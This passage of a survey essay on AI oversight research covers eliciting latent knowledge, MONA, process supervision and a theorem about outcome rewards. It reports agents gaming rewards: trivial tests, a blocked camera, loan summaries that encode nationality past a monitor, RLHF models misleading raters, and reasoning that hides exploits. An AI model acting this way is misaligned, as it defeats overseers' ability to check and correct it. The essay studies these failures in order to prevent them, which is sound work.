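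There is a mathematical argument for why such a program should work, but Christiano didn't expect the overseer to have it. He thought the argument might be harder to find than the program, and that some good methods have no clean argument behind them. The overseer can learn from the forecasts that the program is accurate. She also has to find out what the other rows mean, by searching for the interpretation that best explains both the constraints and the forecasts. Christiano hoped this would be about as hard as finding the program, but called the discussion speculative.

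This standard lets the overseer use the forecast without knowing why the method works, which refusing actions she does not understand would not allow. She must still know everything else the method implies about the world, so she cannot approve it on its record alone.

Several readers used the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a test case, because he produced remarkable formulas by intuition, often without proofs. They asked whether a large group of ordinary people, each doing a small piece of reasoning, could know everything Ramanujan knew by intuition. Christiano replied that a universal system may use an intuition because it works. It has a further duty only when the same intuition also implies things that nobody can check. The group could then reason that "this intuition gives true statements" is simpler, and so more probable, than "this intuition gives true statements only where we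 can check".

Both hypotheses predict the same results wherever anyone checks, so checking more theorems never changes their relative odds. If the first starts 99 times as likely as the second, it will still be 99 times as likely after a million confirmed theorems. One reader feared that the two might be almost equally likely, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgments repeatedly. Even if each judgment is 99% likely to be right, the chance that 100 independent ones are all right is only about 37%.

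Christiano asked where the figure of nearly 50% came from. He added that an intuition that fails on uncheckable questions probably wouldn't be catastrophic unless something was steering it. The hard case is a process that has its own aims and tells the truth until people trust it. To dominate that process, the overseer has to know what it is trying to do, which she can't learn from its answers.

Universality also depends on who is judging. Christiano wrote that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he thinks she knows everything he knows. This is a problem for low-bandwidth overseers, who can't use everything a person knows. One could judge them from a similarly limited point of view, but a reader saw no reason to trust that point of view. Christiano answered that people should be fairly reassured if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI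 to do well, even though the AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have predicted. He considered the definition of universality preliminary and thought none of the systems he listed would be universal in practice without more ideas.

### Getting the model to say what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu turned the same demand into a training problem in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, developers have a model that predicts what a camera will show, and they want to know whether a diamond is still in a vault. They train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions in English, using examples where people are sure of the answer.

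A reporter would do well on those examples by either translating what the model believes about the diamond or working out what a person watching the footage would say. The two methods give the same answers until a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The first method then reports that the diamond is gone, and the second reports that it is still there.

Training may even favour the second reporter. If 100 of 10,000 training answers are wrong because the footage misled the people who wrote them, a perfect translator is marked wrong on those 100, while a perfect imitator of the people gets full marks. The report discussed ways to favour the translator and possible cases in which each would fail. For example, developers could prefer the simpler reporter, but imitating a person might be simpler than translating if the model represents the world very differently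 from the way people do.

Google DeepMind researchers adopted the same aim in 2025 but had no proven method, and the general problem was still open in 2026. That year, a commenter replying to Byrnes proposed rewarding explanations that the simulated overseer can follow, which is close to Dai's earlier rule.

### Can the supervisor keep up with the planner?

Christiano discussed a concrete version of the scheme with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, on 11 December 2022, and Conjecture published the transcript. Christiano described a single network that acts as both a planner and a supervisor. The planner proposes actions, and the supervisor answers questions about them, such as how turning on a machine will affect the temperature of a room. Both learn from the same experience, and a person who can consult the supervisor rates them both. Christiano usually imagined this person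 rating each action before seeing its results.

Alfour asked what would happen if the supervisor could judge plans only one day ahead but the planner then learned to plan years ahead. The planner could propose something that looks fine tomorrow but is disastrous later, and the supervisor would approve it. Christiano did not rule this out, but asked how the planner would learn to plan further ahead without the supervisor learning the same thing. Alfour suggested that a model might search the internet and try techniques until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor could use the same techniques to understand the planner's proposals.

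Christiano worried that the planner might implicitly understand something about a plan that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. He was hopeful because training could always produce a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, so it would produce a different one only if that one scored better. The report on latent knowledge had identified such a competitor, a reporter that imitates people. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the ratings, since a rater who has been fooled will reward the imitator.

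Alfour was more concerned about knowledge that isn't in the planner. A model that takes notes, uses tools and works with copies of itself becomes part of a larger system, which may do the reasoning that matters. Christiano agreed that, in principle, a model with something as simple as pencil and paper could think in ways the model alone can't. Such a system might even disempower people deliberately without representing that fact internally. Even an overseer who knew everything the model knew could then miss the plan.

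Christiano and Alfour disagreed about how much this changes. Christiano compared the problem to one facing people who foresee the invention of writing and worry about what it will do to human values. He thought they would do best to leave their descendants well placed to deal with it. He thought developers should likewise concentrate on aligning the AI systems they build, which will be better able to deal with later changes in how machines think. Alfour expected those changes to come very quickly, but Christiano answered that the systems' ability to handle them would speed up too.

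Both men expected some delay if the dangers became visible. Christiano guessed three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical bad case. If overseers always need several more rounds of amplification to understand what their agents have found, delays of that length would not make refusal practical for long.

By 2026, coding agents routinely searched and edited files as they worked, much as Alfour had described. In 2022 Christiano pointed out that models kept their long-term notes as text, which people could supervise directly. An overseer who can read the notes can follow reasoning that happens outside the model. Alfour feared that a system might start storing information elsewhere in its surroundings without anyone, perhaps even the system itself, noticing. Whether overseers would notice is still unsettled.

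## 2022–2026: approving steps instead of results in trained models

By 2022 language models could write out their reasoning one step at a time, so overseers could approve individual steps as well as the final answer. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought (2022) argued that developers should train on those steps. In a process-based system, people understand how a task divides into parts and supervise each part, whereas developers of an outcome-based system adjust everything at once until the final result scores well.

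Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes do it. An AI system that advises a business could likewise learn to make decisions that look good to a supervisor with AI tools before the results are known. This is close to Christiano's proposals, and Ought gave him and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind most of the credit for any new ideas.

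Forecasts and policies that run for decades produce hardly any results to learn from, and Ought expected that AI systems trained on results would eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurements than to do well. But Ought conceded that training a whole system on one measure can almost always raise that measure further, and that this approach had already won in image recognition and language processing. Ought hoped that a process-based system would reject changes that blurred the role of each part. One reader asked why the people running such a system would keep rejecting those changes under strong pressure to improve the final measure.

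### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, compared the two kinds of training on school arithmetic. Uesato had also worked on the 2020 experiment with the apple-collecting agents. The paper measured final-answer error, the share of problems a model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step. A computer that checks only final answers can filter out wrong ones in training, but it counts a right answer reached through a bad step as a success.

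| What the model learned from | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, then final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples, then a scoring model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Thousands of worked solutions, then a scoring model trained on people's ratings of each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Thousands of worked solutions, then a scoring model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

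Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but far more of them relied on faulty reasoning. Surprisingly, a scoring model trained only to predict whether a partial solution would reach the right answer agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with whether the final answers were right. Perhaps this is because a wrong step in a school math problem usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to their set of problems.

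The reasoning error rates are also rough estimates. People checked 200 problems per model and often disagreed, so the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one checker or both had to find a mistake. The checkers had the official solution and could understand every step. The experiment therefore shows that approving steps can improve a model's reasoning when the overseer can follow it, but it provides little evidence about an agent that knows more than its overseer.

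### One step at a time

Even when a rater judges each step, ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so an agent can learn steps that look good to the rater and also set up an undeserved reward later. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind stopped passing later rewards back to earlier steps. They described Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim.

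Let *s* be the agent's current situation, *a* an action and *r*(*s*, *a*) the immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[all later rewards]

where E again means the average over what might happen, and developers may count distant rewards for less. MONA trains it to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

where *A*(*s*, *a*) is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. She makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

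Both agents can learn to prepare for the future. An ordinary agent discovers which preparations work by trying them, while a MONA agent learns only the ones the overseer expects to work. The researchers proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, but a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the reward and approval for its current step. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about that step.

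### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers built three environments in which an agent could cheat by combining several steps. In the first two, they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model the same rewards under both methods and varied only whether the reward from the second step also trained the first step.

The first environment was a set of 1,149 small programming problems. The agent wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem, and the agent also earned reward for the tests its program passed. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests are equally correct, so each set earns 0.1, and the agent's program would pass seven out of ten thorough tests or all ten trivial ones.

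| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What trains the test-writing under ordinary reinforcement learning | What trains it under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. Ten training runs with each method gave the same pattern.

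The two MONA scores in the table are equal, so MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests but did not add one to write thorough tests. The thorough tests presumably came from Gemini's existing tendencies. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to learn anything. They thought this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

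In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. A monitoring model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could expect at most

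0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the ordinary agent scored well above that, and neither set off the monitor. To find out why the ordinary agent scored higher, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through how it worded other facts.

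In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still concealed it. They concluded that Gemini probably avoided the subject before this training began, so the monitor had not taught it to hide anything. Reasoning that a monitor can't read can therefore arise without training the agent against a monitor.

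The third environment was a grid of sixteen squares with a hole, two boxes and a camera. Each box that went into the hole earned 1, but the episode ended once the camera saw a box go in. The researchers wanted one box in the hole. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and earn 2. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often each agent did this from data that the researchers had released for a neural-network version:

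| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

The MONA agent also stopped cheating when its training started from a policy that always cheated. This suggests that the method changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick. But the approval in this experiment came from an exact calculation of how useful each move was to an agent that behaves as intended, which no human overseer will have for a real task.

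In another environment, the researchers expected two agents in a series of auctions to learn to take turns winning at very low prices under ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent.

### What the agents gave up

A MONA agent almost always earns less measured reward than an ordinary one, because ordinary training maximises total reward and MONA doesn't. In these environments that did no harm, since the extra reward came from cheating. MONA is at a disadvantage when a strategy is good but the overseer can't see why. For example, the researchers thought MONA would be unlikely to find a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. None of their environments contained such a move, so their experiments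 don't measure this disadvantage. The same limit led Byrnes to look for a different kind of approval-directed agent.

The limit is looser than it sounds. The researchers proved that if the approval for each action equals how well a particular expert would do if she took over immediately afterwards, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, she may usually open with one chess move and win 60% of her games, although she would win 70% if she opened with another and then played as usual. The agent will choose the better opening, and it makes the same improvement at every later move. It can therefore beat the expert, but only because the approval contains accurate forecasts of how she would do from every position, and she may not have those forecasts herself.

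MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could write a program that recognised the expected inputs and returned stored answers, but the penalty for long programs kept this from increasing its reward. The researchers advised developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate, and warned that for a very capable system such steps might be extremely short.

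For these reasons they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers should first work harder on detecting cheating, and reserve MONA for cases where a monitor might miss an unacceptable failure. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the cheating that survives is what the monitor can't detect.

### What the overseer had to see

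The protection depends on how the overseer arrives at her forecast. The more she relies on what actually happens after an action, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. *MONA* lists six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| She imagines finishing the task herself | The agent can't use plans that she couldn't carry out |
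| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can use plans that she can follow but couldn't have made |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a trick and report only that the score will be high |
| She finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the score | The agent may nudge her into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Most of the protection is gone |
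| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expected that having the overseer predict an action's usefulness would often be the right choice. They wrote that actions are then "approved only insofar as the overseer can see why they are helpful". This requires more understanding than Christiano asked of Hugh in 2014, but the formula doesn't enforce it, because an overseer can also predict success from a good track record alone.

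The researchers tested a version of the fourth source with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a separate copy of Gemini that did not change during training, and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to word its summaries so that the copy also relied on nationality even though they didn't state it, and the cheating came back.

Simulated outcomes had made Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants more honest, but those assistants couldn't influence the simulation. The simulated decision-maker read only the loan agent's summary, so the agent could influence the outcome later used to judge it.

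The stricter rule, that an overseer should mark down what she doesn't understand, appeared in the discussion of the blog post that announced *MONA*. A commenter proposed that human raters compare possible next steps in an AI system's reasoning and rate a leap they can't follow below a longer series of steps that each make sense, even if the leap is correct. Two AI debaters would help with reasoning too long for a person to read, for instance by pointing out that a step that sounds insightful only rephrases something from much earlier. The commenter admitted that the reasoning could eventually become so long or so clever that the raters' choices no longer had anything to do with success.

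Another commenter feared that agents would learn to please the judges without getting anything done. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, thought this unlikely for weak agents. If an overseer mistakenly approves opening a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, she can approve going back at the next step. He suggested preventing such mistakes by showing her the immediate result of each action, which would give her a little of the hindsight that overseers otherwise lack under MONA.

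The approval in the experiments came from copies of Gemini with written instructions or, in the camera environment, from the exact calculation, rather than from human raters. The results are good evidence about what an agent learns once later rewards no longer reach its earlier steps, but the experiments did not test whether people can forecast the usefulness of a capable agent's steps well enough to train it.

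### Learned overseers and rewards for every step

Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera environment with approval from simple learned models. One model estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates was the agent's reward. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

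Heath pointed out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The training runs were also at least 300 times shorter than the original ones, so longer training might restore the agent's ability or bring back the cheating. Heath mostly ran each setting only once. The learned approval also gave up one of MONA's main attractions, which is that it is meant to work when nobody can recognise the cheating. The second model had to learn from examples that somebody had already identified as cheating.

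Meanwhile, many developers began rewarding individual steps for a different reason. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about any particular step, so supervising steps has become a central technical problem. Newer methods estimate how promising each step is, or score software agents' steps against written criteria. They are mainly meant to help the agent reach a good result sooner, and they don't require anyone to understand the step.

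*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that maximising total step reward leads to the same behaviour as rewarding the final outcome exactly when no action with a worse outcome ever equals or beats the best action in total step reward. Meeting this condition is desirable when the outcome measure is right. In the camera environment, the best measured outcome comes from blocking the camera, so step rewards that met the condition would teach the agent to block it. MONA works there because its step rewards do not meet the condition.

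Agents can also follow an approved process only superficially. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that includes MONA among its remedies, describes agents that call the tools a procedure requires but ignore what the tools return. An overseer who checks only that the agent consulted a database will approve of this.

### Raters, checkable answers and stated reasoning

MONA doesn't stop a model from persuading an overseer to approve a single bad step, so its safety depends on how often overseers approve such steps. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this for ordinary approval training using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that grew out of the 2017 backflip experiment. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After the training, they accepted wrong answers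 more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. The models had not become better at the tasks. They had earned more reward for answers that looked right, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone.

The time limit matters because Christiano always wanted the overseer to have capable help and more time to think than the agent. The study shows how quickly approval can stop reflecting quality when she has neither.

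One remedy is to train models to give answers that are easier to check, as Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, while a larger model learned to convince it, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes with deliberately wrong ones. Over several rounds, people with little time became more accurate at checking the honest solutions but less accurate at catching the deliberately wrong ones. The improvement on honest solutions came without training the model on human judgments.

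The model trained to write checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely to get the right answer. Christiano had feared this tradeoff in 2018, and it appeared here on problems that a child can solve, where the only difficulty was that the solutions became hard to read.

Developers could also read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, instead of judging the answer. This resembles the 2016 suggestion that an agent report on how it reached its output, and it works only if the reasoning mentions what the model relied on. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

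The researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw let them earn reward without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases. An overseer who approved of this reasoning would have approved of the exploitation without knowing about it.

The tasks were easy enough that the models could use a hint without mentioning it in writing. Written reasoning may be more informative about plans too complicated to carry out without writing them down. But reasoning that affects a decision can still mislead a reader. The loan agent's summary did, even though it was the only information that reached the second step. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that some researchers want developers to limit how hard they train on the written reasoning, and to accept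 some loss of performance, to keep it readable.

### A theorem about rewarding results

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) makes a theoretical case against rewarding outcomes. It defines consequentialist objectives as those that score only what happens, and distinguishes them from objectives that score the agent's actions, as in imitation. The paper proves that an extremely capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective will bring about a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants.

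They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something worthless. The designer's true reward ranges from −1 to 1. Let

- *q* = a low score, slightly above what an agent gets on average when it pursues the best goal anyone could choose without knowing the designer's wishes
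- *T* = the threshold for catastrophe, which lies between *q* and the score of the best behaviour anyone could choose in complete ignorance
- *p* = the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest

If the agent's expected score is at least *T*, the objective must contain at least this much information about the designer's wishes:

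bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*q*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *q*))]

If *T* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, no more than the file size of a small photograph. If *p* is one in a million billion, she needs about 290 terabytes. The theorem's requirement is therefore demanding only if any particular outcome is very unlikely to be achievable, or if safe outcomes are extremely rare.

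Marklund and colleagues think both are true of realistic tasks. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and test results. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need to list millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the agent couldn't achieve the first ones. These figures are rough estimates.

The proof also needs several conditions:

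- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment perfectly and finds the behaviour that scores highest.
- The designer's wishes are unrelated to which outcomes are achievable.
- The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another.

The last condition is the least realistic, because somebody who dislikes a power cut on Tuesday will dislike one on Wednesday. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, provided that the groups are independent. Grouping makes little difference if similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. Neither version covers an agent that can work out from many examples what people value in general, as developers hope trained models will.

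The theorem has to be reconciled with the success of training on results. This is easy for AlphaZero and AlphaProof, whose objectives left nothing out. Developers now commonly train language-model agents with outcome rewards too, and another result in the same work may explain why this succeeds. However little information an objective contains, some agent with limited ability to pursue it does better than the best ignorant behaviour, as long as some of the best ignorant behaviours really are better than others. Developers already limit their systems in this way when they keep a model close to its original behaviour or stop its training early.

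On this account, rewarding results makes systems more useful up to some level of ability and catastrophic beyond it. One would expect years of good results below that level, but also if the danger didn't exist. Many systems also stop learning before people use them, and Marklund and colleagues left open when such systems are safe.

The theorem does not show that approving actions is safe. An overseer who rates the steps of a research project can still approve a disastrous step, and an approval score calculated from results has the same weakness as rewarding the results directly. Marklund and colleagues also explain that developers will want to reward results anyway, because they could then reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

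Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could instead keep updating the objective while watching the agent work, and let the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Christiano's schemes already did something like this. The theorem does not cover an objective that changes in this way, and they left open whether such an objective would prevent the catastrophe.
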